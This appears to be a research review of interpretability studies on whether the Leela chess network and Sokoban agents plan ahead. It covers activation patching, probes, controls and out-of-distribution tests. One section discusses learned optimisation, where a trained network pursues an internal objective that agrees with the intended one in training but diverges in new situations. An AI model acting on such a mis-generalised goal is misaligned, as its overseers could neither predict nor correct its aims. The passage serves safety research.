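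Lin and colleagues tested a larger Leela network, BT4, without search on Lichess mating puzzles. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% on mates in one to 97.0% on mates in two, 89.0% on mates in three, 77.6% on mates in four and 70.7% on mates in five. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides' moves. Accuracy fell less between mates in four and five than between mates in three and four. It should have collapsed between mates in four and five if BT4 could follow no line past the 7th move and could find only mates that it had followed to the end. BT4 may look further ahead than T82, or the first move of a long mate may often look good for reasons that don't require seeing the end.

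### Which heads respond to which lines

L12H12, the head that often connects h4 to g6 in puzzles like the knight sacrifice, also responds to later moves. In puzzles labelled 11223, it carries information from the 5th move's target square to the target squares of both the 3rd and 1st moves. In some groups of seven-move puzzles, it carries a little information from the 7th move's target square to the 1st move's. If the AAC pattern occurs twice in a line, as in 11223, the later occurrence usually has priority.

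According to Cruz, the head L12H12 responds to the pattern of squares and not to a fixed point in the line, which would be surprising if Leela had learned every tactic separately. Although the head can serve several moves, it runs only once in each forward pass, so it cannot repeat its work as a loop in a program would. If it carries information from the 5th move's square to the 3rd's, another head in a later layer would have to use the result to carry information to the 1st's.

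The rule also has exceptions. Puzzles labelled 12334 end in AAC, so the head should mainly read the 5th move's square, but it carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st. In 12344 puzzles it seems to do something else, and in 1234567 puzzles it moves information between squares that Cruz did not identify. He also formed the rule from the same puzzles he uses to support it, so it still needs a test on new ones.

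Two other heads carry information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square in certain kinds of five-move lines, all of which begin with the opponent capturing the piece that just moved. L12H17 matters most when the 4th and 5th moves land on different squares, especially if the 5th returns to the square of the 1st. In 11231 lines, for example, Leela relies more on L12H17 than on L12H12. L12H17 has little effect in three-move puzzles.

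L13H3 has a smaller role. It responds when the opponent's 4th move captures the piece that made the 3rd move, as in 11223, or when the player's 5th move captures the piece that made the 4th, as in 11233.

These descriptions do not cover every case. L12H17 has a strong effect on puzzles labelled 12223, even though the opponent's first reply does not capture the piece that just moved. Two heads in layer 11, L11H10 and L11H13, matter when the first three moves all land on the same square. But cutting their connections between the squares of the line has little effect, so their contribution is unclear.

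None of these heads determines the move alone. In three-move puzzles, the largest average effect of patching any head is 0.73, for L12H12 in the 112 group. That would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%.

L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in mate, while L12H17 matters more when it does not. Cruz infers that Leela has mechanisms specific to checkmate. An explicit search doesn't need these, because it applies the same procedure to every line and counts mate as a win. But puzzles that end in mate may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how many replies the opponent has, so mate itself may not explain the difference between the heads.

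### Positions with two good lines

To find out whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz needed positions in which two lines were about equally attractive to it. He started from the roughly 4.06 million puzzles on Lichess and kept those with the following properties:

- Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and one of them was the puzzle's solution.
- After either first move, Leela gave one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gave one follow-up at least 70%.
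- The solution was three moves long and did not end in mate.
- The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines landed on four different squares, and in each line the reply and the 3rd move landed on different squares.

The small network also had to find the puzzle difficult and the reply predictable. Only 609 puzzles remained, about one in 6,700.

In an invented example, White can start with a knight move to g6 and continue with a rook move to h4, or start with a bishop move to f7 and continue with a queen move to d5. Cruz altered each position so that both first moves remained legal but Leela rated them much lower. He then patched one square at a time and measured the log-odds of both first moves.

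Patching f7 consistently raised the odds of the knight move, which is unsurprising because the activations on f7 feed directly into the logit for the bishop move. More informatively, patching d5, where the queen would land two moves later, often raised the odds of the knight move too. Similarly, patching h4 often raised the odds of the bishop move.

The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line and varied between groups. They were clearest in the groups where L12H12 is important. Cruz plots four groups, of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles (267 in total).

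These results suggest that Leela compares lines, because its preference for the knight move depends on how the bishop line continues. Jenner raised an alternative in his post about his and his colleagues' work. A network might examine a single promising line and, if that line failed, choose some safe move it hadn't examined. Such a network would depend on the later square of only one line, whereas Cruz found effects in both directions. But his results are averages, and they could look the same if the network examined only the knight line in some puzzles and only the bishop line in others.

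### What else could produce the two-line result

The way Leela converts logits into probabilities may explain the result without any direct interaction between the lines. Suppose that the knight and bishop moves each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share the remaining 10%. Patching d5 lowers the bishop move's logit by 1 and leaves every other logit unchanged. The knight move's new probability is

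0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45·e⁻¹ + 0.10) ≈ 0.63

The knight move's log-odds have risen by about 0.73 only because the probabilities must add up to 1. Nothing about the move has changed inside the network. One could check for this by comparing the knight move with the moves in neither line. In the example, the knight move is 4.5 times as likely as those moves together, both before and after patching. If patching d5 also raised this ratio, some part of the network would have to be using information about the bishop line to assess the knight move.

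Scoring each first move separately and choosing the highest is still a simple form of comparison. If each score reflects a worked-out line, Leela is doing a small part of what a search does. But each score could instead come from a stored multi-move pattern that includes the later square. The bishop move's logit would then fall when d5 changed, even if Leela had never represented the queen move as a future event. Cruz acknowledges he cannot say definitively whether any of his results reflect true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

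His ablation results suggest that the network scores each line separately. In the two-line puzzles, attention head L12H12 carried information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square within each line, with no significant exchange between the lines.

Cruz did see crossing in another type of position, where two different first moves each lead to mate in two. None of the Lichess puzzles had this form, so he composed some by hand. In these, L12H12 also connected the 3rd move's square in one line with the 1st move's square in the other. He suggests this may reflect a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. It could equally mean that the head does not reliably match each follow-up to its own first move, particularly in positions unlike any in training. Leela did not always choose a mating move in the hand-composed positions.

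Cruz also found that L12H12 favours the squares of the correct line even when Leela plays a different move. The forgotten puzzles studied by Sandmann and colleagues show the same thing on a much larger scale. Leela can therefore process information about a line it doesn't choose, which is necessary for comparing lines. But those experiments follow only the rejected line, so they don't show whether Leela also worked out a continuation for the move it preferred.

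Lin and colleagues studied the question without choosing squares in advance. They trained simpler components to imitate BT4's attention and feed-forward steps, which divided the network's computation into thousands of features, each active on only a few squares. One feature marks an opponent's knight, and another marks squares where the player's queen or rook could give mate. They removed features one at a time to find the 100 that most affected each of the two highest-ranked moves in a position.

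On randomly chosen positions, the feature sets for the top two moves overlapped by 7.05% on average, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in either set. When the top move was far ahead of the second, the overlap was only 1.63%. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The finding is good evidence that BT4 assesses candidate moves largely separately, but weaker evidence that it works out a line for each. The policy head computes a move's logit from the move's start and end squares, so even a network that used only simple rules would probably need mostly different features for different moves.

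In the knight puzzle, Lin and colleagues did find features for the later rook attack on h4, along with others that carried this information back to g6. But the comparison can be unreliable. In another example, White can give mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen capture.

Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raises the mating move's probability to 91.7%. A search that looked one move ahead and recognised mate would not depend on that pawn. BT4 rarely misses a mate in one, but this example shows that it can give three candidate moves similar probabilities even when one of them is checkmate.

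All of this evidence concerns alternatives for the player to move. A chess search also has to compare the opponent's defences, because a sacrifice fails if a single reply refutes it. Cruz required the opponent's reply to be predictable in both lines, and Jenner and colleagues required this in one. Cruz also found no significant direct effect from patching the opponent's 4th move, and neither study found one for the 2nd. The experiments therefore do not show whether Leela compares several defences.

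### What fifteen layers allow

Leela's architecture limits what kind of search it could perform. One pass has 15 layers, so information can move between squares at most 15 times in succession. If Leela worked through a line in order and needed two layers per move, it could cover seven moves. This matches Cruz's estimate, but probably by coincidence, since two layers per move is only a guess and some layers must do other work, such as registering which pieces attack each other.

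The patching results also suggest that Leela doesn't work through a line in strict order. L12H12 reads the squares of the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves in the same layer, so the information it carries back from them must be available before layer 12. Information about the 3rd move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11. This leaves few layers to work out the 5th move after the 3rd, so Leela probably processes them at least partly in parallel.

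Because a network computes in parallel, it can cover more moves than it has successive steps. In the knight puzzle, one part of the network could detect that a capture on g6 pulls the black pawn off the h-file, while another detects that a rook on h4 would give mate if that file were open. One more step could combine these. By joining neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, a network could in principle connect eight moves in three rounds.

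Looking ahead without search works best when each move has one sensible reply, as in the selected puzzles. With three reasonable choices at every turn, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 different lines of seven moves. Leela has 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations after each layer, and these also have to hold all its other information about the position, so it would have to discard most lines early or treat many as equivalent.

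A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that a network able to follow one line should be able to follow several, because neural networks tend to have more computing power than they need and language models seem able to work on several answers at once. The result might resemble a beam search, which keeps only a few of the most promising lines at each step.

The same reader pointed out that Leela's layers do not share parameters, so a procedure that one layer has learned is not automatically available to the next. The network could extend a line by repeating the same operation only if training had produced that operation separately in several layers.

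An explicit search has neither restriction. A search of 800 evaluations runs the same network up to 800 times, or through about 12,000 layers in total. It can use the result of one evaluation to decide which position to examine next, and continue for longer when the position is difficult. If Leela searches internally, it therefore probably considers a few lines side by side over a short distance, with little opportunity to return to a line it has dropped.

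### Whether the network has a goal that could be replaced

Even if Leela compares lines, its method might have little in common with a general search program. Jenner writes in his post that any search inside Leela would be specific to chess and would probably involve many heuristics. He adds that Leela could search without explicitly representing the goal of winning.

The full engine's objective can be replaced without changing the rest of its search program. The program scores positions by the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. If a programmer substituted the probability of a draw, the same program would start looking for draws, although the policy head's priors would still steer it towards winning attempts at first. Jenner calls the single place that holds the objective a "goal slot".

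Jenner considers it quite unlikely that Leela has a replaceable goal, though his team did not look for one. The value head does not provide such a goal for an internal search, because the policy and value heads both receive the final activations, and the policy head therefore cannot use the value head's estimate to choose a move. Any evaluation that guides an internal search would have to happen in earlier layers. Cruz's finding that different attention heads matter in mating and non-mating lines fits Jenner's expectation, because it suggests that the aim of giving mate is built into particular mechanisms. One might have to change many of them to make Leela pursue something else.

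The question matters because of learned optimisation, the possibility that training could produce a network that is itself an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. That objective might agree with the intended one during training but differ from it in new situations, where the network would then competently pursue the wrong aim. If the objective were stored in a distinct part of the network, researchers might also be able to find, read and replace it.

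If Jenner is right, Leela falls outside this definition even if it compares several lines, because it has no explicit objective. Look-ahead in Leela would then be only weak evidence that training produces optimisers of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. Jenner gives this as one reason he considers the results more interesting scientifically than useful for AI safety.

Another reader replied that look-ahead could be useful to researchers even without an explicit objective. If they could read the future actions a network predicts it will take, they could see what its present action is meant to lead to. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than his post had implied, but he doubted that the method would transfer easily. In chess, positions and moves are clearly defined, and stronger engines can supply the correct reason for a move. A network acting in the real world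 would offer neither advantage. Jenner added that even for Leela, researchers could not have learned from the results so far whether it was trying to win or pursuing some other objective that usually coincides with winning.

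## Whether the experiments can tell a general procedure from stored patterns

Jenner and p.b. agree that Leela's preference for the knight sacrifice depends on h4, and that L12H12 often carries information from h4 to g6. They disagree about whether this information comes from a general look-ahead procedure or from stored patterns. Both accounts fit the published measurements, so more patching on the same kind of puzzle probably wouldn't settle the disagreement. Settling it would take an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results.

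### Where the predictions differ

*What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* reproduces the exchange between p.b. and Jenner. For p.b., the crucial difference is generalisation. A network that looks ahead could find a tactic that its training data never contained, while one that relies on patterns could not. In a forcing line, the network that looks ahead could even predict such a mate with near certainty. The other predictions in the table follow from this difference.

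| | General procedure | Stored patterns | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar positions | Success depends on how long the line is and how much it branches | Success falls when training lacked the tactic | For Leela, only the composed problems. For other networks, mixed |
| Reuse of mechanisms | The same components handle early and late moves in many kinds of tactics | Different tactics mostly have their own components | For Leela, considerable reuse with exceptions |
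| Chosen move and predicted result | Finding a mate brings a high predicted chance of winning | The right move can come with a low predicted chance | For Leela, conflicting |
| Training data | A few examples of a new tactic are enough | The network needs many examples, including the exceptions | Proposals only |

The evidence on reuse comes from Leela itself, but it does little to distinguish a general procedure from stored patterns. Besides the attention heads, Jenner more tentatively cites the probe as a sign of shared mechanisms. The probe uses a single pair of matrices to decode the 3rd move across thousands of puzzles, so Leela must store that move in much the same form each time. But Leela could still work out the move in different ways, and p.b. also accepts that patterns can build on shared circuits.

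A lack of reuse would be hard to interpret too. Leela's layers have separate parameters, so even a general procedure might exist in several partial copies. The piece movement heads divide the work by type of piece, which is also consistent with a general procedure, since ordinary chess programs have separate code for knight and rook moves.

Evidence from the agreement between the chosen move and the predicted result is mixed. The composed problems from p.b. suggest stored patterns, while L12H12's importance for both output heads suggests a common basis for the two. In the interview with Filan, Jenner described a related small trial using a few puzzles in which either of two first moves started a mating sequence. When his team intervened on one of these moves, the value head still predicted a win, but when they intervened on both, the prediction fell by more than the two separate effects combined.

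The evaluation thus behaved roughly like a logical "or", staying high as long as one mate remained. The team never ran a full experiment on this because they had no easy way to find many such puzzles automatically. The result would also fit stored patterns, since a network that recognises two winning configurations should still predict a win when only one remains.

### How the selection of positions affects patching

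Jenner and colleagues filtered first the puzzles and then the altered positions, and both filters favour cases in which a later square matters. The puzzle filter removes positions where the small network finds the player's moves. In the remaining puzzles, the first move must be good for a reason the small network misses, and in a three-move line that reason will often be the player's follow-up. The filter for altered positions rejects changes that affect the small network's output, such as a new pawn that attacks g6. The remaining changes are more likely to spoil the follow-up on h4.

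Some invented numbers show how strong this selection could be. Suppose that half of the changes that refute the knight move do so at g6 and half at h4. If the small network notices 90% of those at g6 but only 20% of those at h4, the share of accepted changes that act at h4 is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

Patching detects only differences between two runs, and in this example nearly nine out of ten pairs would differ at h4 by construction. That is reasonable when the aim is to find where Leela handles the follow-up, but it also means any network that solves these puzzles, by whatever method, should show a large effect at h4.

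Sorting the alterations by how they spoil the tactic would be more informative. In p.b.'s description of the pattern, a queen or bishop must cover g8 to stop the king escaping there. Moving that piece away ruins the mate without touching h4 or the h-file. If Leela represents the rook move together with its result on h4, the activations there should still change, and patching them should still make Leela less likely to choose the knight move. If Leela checks separate conditions and combines them on g6, information about g8 could reach g6 without passing through h4. This test would remove the effect of always disturbing the same square, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because a network that relies on stored patterns might also combine its conditions on h4.

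Patching adds information as well as removing it. Cruz noticed that squares outside the principal variation suddenly become important in the last layer. He traced most of this to the target square of the move that Leela prefers in the altered position. Copying that square's activations raises that move's logit, so the correct move loses probability even though nothing about it has changed. A drop in the correct move's log-odds therefore doesn't by itself show that the patched square held information supporting it.

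The error bars cover only statistical error, not problems of this kind. The statistical error is small because the dataset is large, but Jenner and colleagues warn that unknown systematic errors could be far larger.

### Zeroed attention weights

In each attention head, the 64 weights a square uses to combine information from the board add up to 1. Suppose that in L12H12, g6 gives h4 a weight of 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 over the other squares. Zeroing the connection to h4 leaves weights that add up to 0.2, which no chess position can produce. The head then contributes unusually little to g6, and the later layers were never trained to handle that. Some of the damage could come from this abnormal state rather than from the loss of information from h4.

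The usual control, zeroing the other 4,095 weights, doesn't fully answer this concern. In the example, it removes only 0.2 of the weight with which g6 takes in information, so it causes less disruption than the main intervention at the square that matters most for the knight move. Sandmann and colleagues' additional control, which cuts only the strongest of the other connections, probably matches the size of the removed weight better, but that connection may lead to a square with little influence on the move. A fairer comparison would leave the weight in place and replace what h4 sends with its average over many puzzles. g6 would then receive a contribution of ordinary size that carries no information specific to this position.

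The concern is greater for the piece movement heads, where the experimenters zeroed many weights across many layers at once. As controls, they did the same on a random square or in the heads for other pieces. This had little effect, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### A stronger control for the probe

The probe for the 3rd move target square reaches 92% accuracy on Leela and 15% on a network with random parameters. The random network is a weak baseline, because almost any network that had learned something about chess would do better. Random layers scramble the board without analysing it, and the probe scores each candidate from the activations of only two squares.

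A more demanding control would train a modest network to predict the 3rd move from only the board and the target square of the 1st move, much as McGrath and colleagues compared their probes for chess concepts with probes trained directly on the input. If this network reached 80%, most of the 92% would require only fairly simple regularities, such as the tendency of a rook to give mate on an open file next to the king, whereas if it reached 30%, Leela's internal computation would account for most of the probe's success.

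A network trained from scratch on the roughly 16,000 training puzzles might do badly only because it had too few examples to learn chess from. Applying a similar probe to the small network used for filtering would avoid this problem, because that network already plays chess but gives the player's moves in these puzzles little probability. If the probe could also predict the 3rd move from that network's activations, then a network's activations can contain readable information about a future move even when the network can't use it.

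Whatever control is used, the probe can't show whether Leela uses the information. The probe is 92% accurate, but the connection between the two squares is the largest weight in L12H12 in only 29.8% of puzzles. These figures measure different things, and other heads may use the information too, but the gap suggests there may be much of it that no known component uses.

### Chess transformers on unfamiliar positions

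Cruz suggests testing look-ahead on positions absent from the training data, or under slightly changed rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran tests of this kind on a different network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters to imitate the engine Stockfish, using roughly 528 million positions from Lichess games. The network received each position as a line of text and learned to output the move that Stockfish had scored highest. Its output was not restricted to legal moves.

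Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They therefore know that the network never saw such positions, whereas nobody can be sure that Leela never saw the positions in the Lichess puzzles.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Whole solution correct |
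|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | |
| Random knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | |

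The puzzles are the most relevant to the dispute, and the network does almost as well on the unfamiliar ones as on the familiar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, gaps of three or four percentage points could be chance. However, the positions are unfamiliar only in their material. A third queen in a corner doesn't change a mating pattern on the other side of the board, so a network with stored patterns could also solve most of these puzzles. The result is evidence that the network doesn't rely on memorising whole positions, but p.b. does not claim that it does.

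All four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, which cannot move because it shields its own king. In one, the network moved its queen to g2, which would have been mate if the queen had not been shielding its own king from White's queen. The network seems to have detected the mate but not the pin. It made such an illegal move in only four of 342 positions with a pinned piece, so it usually accounts for pins. Leela cannot make this error because its policy head removes illegal moves.

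The lower figures in the table are harder to interpret because a move that differs from Stockfish's may be just as good. A player with an extra queen often has several winning moves, and this is probably even more common in the random positions, where White has two to four rooks and up to 15 knights against a lone king.

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, which makes memorised openings useless. Mészáros and colleagues say that Stockfish and the network only ever choose from 12 of the moves available in the starting positions. A random choice among those 12 would match Stockfish's first choice 8% of the time and fall among its top ten 83% of the time. The network picks Stockfish's first choice 22.7% of the time, which is well above chance, but its 88.8% for the top ten is too close to chance to mean much.

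The researchers also had the network play full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, where its rating relative to the same opponents was about 240 points lower. Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the network took over after the opening, and missing opening knowledge can't be the only cause of the drop.

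On Lichess, where it mostly played people and other bots, its ratings were nearly the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people also rely on memorised openings and so play worse in Chess960 too, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The Lichess ratings are less reliable than the tournament results because they could not choose the opponents there.

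Horde changes the rules more. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last against versions of a Stockfish program adapted to the game. It won 31 of 250 games as White and apparently 45 of 250 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but the results table shows 76 as the total for both colours. The network had learned to target the opponent's king, which White doesn't have in Horde. It still won some games as Black, probably because a general preference for captures happens to suit the new aim.

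A smaller network lost more strength in Chess960. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues report that a transformer with 9 million parameters, also trained on Stockfish's evaluations, had a Lichess blitz rating against bots of 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960. They conclude that the change was probably too large for their models. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a similar fall for the team's 270-million-parameter network, but the published Chess960 test used the smaller one.

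General language models show a comparable weakness. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) finds decent play in positions that resemble likely training material and brittle play elsewhere. Letting the models reason before answering reduced illegal moves and errors, but helped less in unfamiliar positions. The researchers could not guarantee that the supposedly unfamiliar positions were absent from the training data.

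None of these networks is Leela, which learns to reproduce the visit counts of a search rather than imitate a single best move. Leela's architecture also gives each square its own activations and builds in part of the geometry of chess. The tests measure how well the networks play, not how they choose their moves, so a fall in rating could come from weaker judgement of quiet positions while any tactical look-ahead remained intact. The results make it plausible that strong play without search depends partly on familiarity, but they don't show whether Leela's handling of tactics does.

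### A spectrum from look-up table to brute-force search

Jenner doubts that there is a clear boundary between stored patterns and a general procedure for such tests to detect. In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* he uses the knight puzzle to describe cases between a look-up table and a brute-force search.

A network could learn the tactic for exactly these squares, or a slightly more general version that also works in mirror image, with the black king on a8. More generally still, it could learn that the h7 pawn is "effectively pinned" because capturing on g6 would open the h-file against the king. The pawn then doesn't really protect g6, so the network could also find captures there by pieces other than the knight.

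Exceptions can generalise by degrees in the same way. Suppose the training data contain a rook check on h4 that a bishop blocks on h6. The network might learn to expect the block only in that case, for any rook check on the h-file, or for a rook check on any file. It might extend the idea to checks by a bishop, or even to a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. Jenner sees no step at which pattern recognition turns into look-ahead. In the most general case, the network's success would depend only on a simple measure of difficulty, such as the depth of a line and the number of replies. He doesn't expect to see such a network, and notes that people don't play like this either.

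p.b. considers every step on this ladder to be pattern recognition with wider patterns. In p.b.'s view, look-ahead means seeing what is there after a move, whether or not the tactic belongs to a broad family. p.b. adds that the objection to the experiments doesn't require a sharp boundary between pattern recognition and look-ahead. It holds as long as some networks that clearly only recognise patterns would produce the same patching and probing results.

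That reply seems right about the experiments, and Jenner conceded that it doesn't require a sharp boundary. But his ladder is useful for designing better experiments, because it turns a question of definition into something measurable. Researchers could test a network on tactics that differ more and more from anything in its training data. If the network looks ahead in p.b.'s sense, its accuracy should stay nearly level as long as the lines are equally difficult, whereas if it relies on narrow patterns, its accuracy should collapse after the smallest change. A gradual decline would fit Jenner's guess that Leela lies in the middle, and would show how far its abilities extend beyond its training examples.

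### Fine-tuning on helpmates

In a helpmate, the pieces move as usual, but both sides cooperate to bring about checkmate. p.b. suggested fine-tuning Leela on helpmates. A learned procedure for looking ahead should adapt quickly, since following a line of moves works the same way whoever benefits, while a large store of patterns about forcing moves and best defences should be nearly useless. However, p.b. expected the result to be hard to interpret.

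Jenner doubted that the test would distinguish a general procedure from stored patterns. He expected a fine-tuned Leela to learn helpmates faster than a network trained from scratch, but thought that most of the advantage would come from something closer to pattern recognition than to search. Leela has already learned how pieces move and which arrangements around a king are mate, and both would help with helpmates whether it uses a general procedure or stored patterns. He knew of no experiment for which he and p.b. would clearly make different predictions.

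Slow learning would be ambiguous as well, because Leela might have learned to look ahead only in lines where the opponent resists. It could then look ahead well in ordinary play and still fail when the opponent cooperates. Researchers would learn more from the test if they also examined the network after fine-tuning. If L12H12 carried information back from the final mating square in helpmates after very little training, Leela would probably be applying an existing mechanism to new lines, though this wouldn't show how general the mechanism was.

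### Withholding a tactic from training

p.b. proposed another test as a thought experiment, and it controls directly what the network has seen. It would use a network with two outputs, one for the best move and one for whether the position contains a forced mate. The experimenter picks a tactic and removes it from the training examples for mate prediction, but keeps it in those for the best move. After training, the network should still play the tactic correctly. The test is whether it also predicts the mate.

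A network that looks ahead could follow its own predicted moves to the final position and recognize checkmate, while one that relies on patterns would never have learned to connect this arrangement with a forced mate. p.b. expected the network being tested to predict the mate in few or none of the test positions, and would take that result to show that it hadn't really learned look-ahead.

Jenner expected the mate output to generalise correctly for a very narrow tactic. He was much less sure about a broad family, such as all back-rank mates, though he still found it plausible if both outputs were simple heads on a shared network. The more computation was separate for each output, the less he expected the knowledge to transfer.

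Success would fit both look-ahead and stored patterns. The shared layers would still learn from the best-move examples that the withheld tactic works. From other tactics, the mate output could learn that a strong signal of this kind usually means mate, and it could then predict the withheld mate without following any line. Failure would count more clearly against look-ahead, especially in short lines where the network finds every move.

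Removing the tactic from both kinds of examples would rule this out. The network would then have to find the first move of a combination that was absent from its training, which is the case p.b.'s definition depends on. The experiment is more practical for a network like T82 than for AlphaZero, because T82 learned from stored games, which researchers could filter before training a new copy. Mészáros and colleagues did the equivalent for unusual material.

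Filtering by tactic would be harder than counting queens, because a program would have to recognise every position where the tactic is available, even if nobody played it. The visit counts of earlier positions could also leak the tactic, since the search may have found it several moves before it appeared on the board.

Researchers could also use such training runs to measure how much data the network needs, by putting the removed positions back in small numbers and recording when it starts to find the tactic. If the network combines general skills, a few examples should be enough, perhaps even for it to recognize when the tactic fails. If it is building a new pattern, it should at first recommend the tactic too often and learn each exception only from examples of that exception.

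## What stronger evidence of planning looks like in other networks

Researchers have changed the plans inside networks trained on simpler tasks than chess, and the networks then carried out the new plans. Most of this work concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent on a grid pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one bad push against a wall can make the level unsolvable. Sokoban has no opponent and every action has one fixed result, so a plan is a sequence of the agent's own actions, which researchers can compare with what the agent later does. A plan in chess also depends on the opponent's replies.

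### An agent that plays better with more time

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) study agents of a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each agent is a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from one turn to the next. It runs its three layers three times before each action, for a total of nine layers of computation. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels and a small penalty for every step. Unlike Leela, it never learned from the results of a search.

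Because the network is recurrent, experimenters can give the agent more time by repeatedly showing it the starting position and ignoring the actions it picks. Six of these "thinking steps" add 54 layers of computation and, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, raise the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. The agent solves some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent puts the first box in those levels on a target about four steps too early, which can block the other boxes.

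The agent also takes extra time without being forced to. Early in a level, it often walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. Giving it six thinking steps removes about three quarters of these early circles. Agents trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty replaced much of the circling with standing still.

Leela always processes a position with 15 layers, so this test has no direct equivalent in chess. Even in Sokoban, the benefit of extra time is only indirect evidence of planning. Bush and colleagues point out that other mechanisms could produce behaviour that looks like planning, so both teams examined the agent's internal state.

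### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent stores its plan square by square. For each square, they asked which way the agent would next push a box off it in that level. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. Their probe takes the 32 activations g on one square in one layer and gives answer k the score w_k · g, where w_k is a learned vector. It has 160 parameters, compared with about 49,000 in the chess probe.

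Comparison probes trained on the raw board at the same square, or on the 3 × 3 patch around it, did far worse. The chess probe has no such control. However, the comparison probes were given only a small part of the board, so the gap mainly shows that the network brings useful information to the square from elsewhere.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar probe on difficult Sokoban levels and found that it predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. In chess, Cruz's probes for the 7th move did only slightly better than probes on a random network. Part of that difference must come from the games, since Sokoban has no opponent who can disrupt a plan.

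To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the required direction to the first square of the long route:

g′ = g + w_k

An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 27.8% to 33.7% for vectors of similar length from untrained probes. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for the vectors from untrained probes. The experimenters marked a direction only at the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest itself.

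These levels were simple and made by hand. On difficult standard levels, edits by Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a box's next push in 49.3% of cases. The figure rises to 82.5% if success means that at least one of the three alternative directions works. Edits mostly failed when the new push would have left the box stuck.

Their probe for the agent's own direction was also fairly accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false predictions) of 72.3%, but edits based on it changed the action in only 7.1% of cases. A network can therefore contain information about its future actions that a probe can read but that has little influence on what the network does next. The information the chess probe reads from Leela could likewise have little influence on its moves.

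### How the agent builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without a probe. The agent's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of activations matching the board. They identified 59 of these as path channels. A strong activation in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

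Because single channels carry the plan, the researchers could examine the weights that connect them. In one example, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The agent first activates a few squares next to the box and the target. Other weights then extend these activations one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, and weaker weights add turns.

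If an extension runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative activation that spreads back along the path and weakens it, so another route can take over. Finally, channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. In the example, both routes are active at first, but within about two steps only one is. When the researchers zeroed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

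This description also predicts what happens on new levels. The agent, trained on 10 × 10 grids, solves one type of zigzag level only up to 15 × 15. The researchers saw that activations faded along very long routes, so they made the weights that maintain them 20% stronger. The agent then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, although the researchers also had to replace its output layer with one that accepts larger boards.

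The result comes close to what p.b. means by look-ahead. The extension weights encode where each push leads, and the agent applies them in levels larger than any it has seen. But the agent's architecture makes such a general rule easier to learn, because it uses the same weights on every square and repeats the same layers, whereas Leela's layers share no weights.

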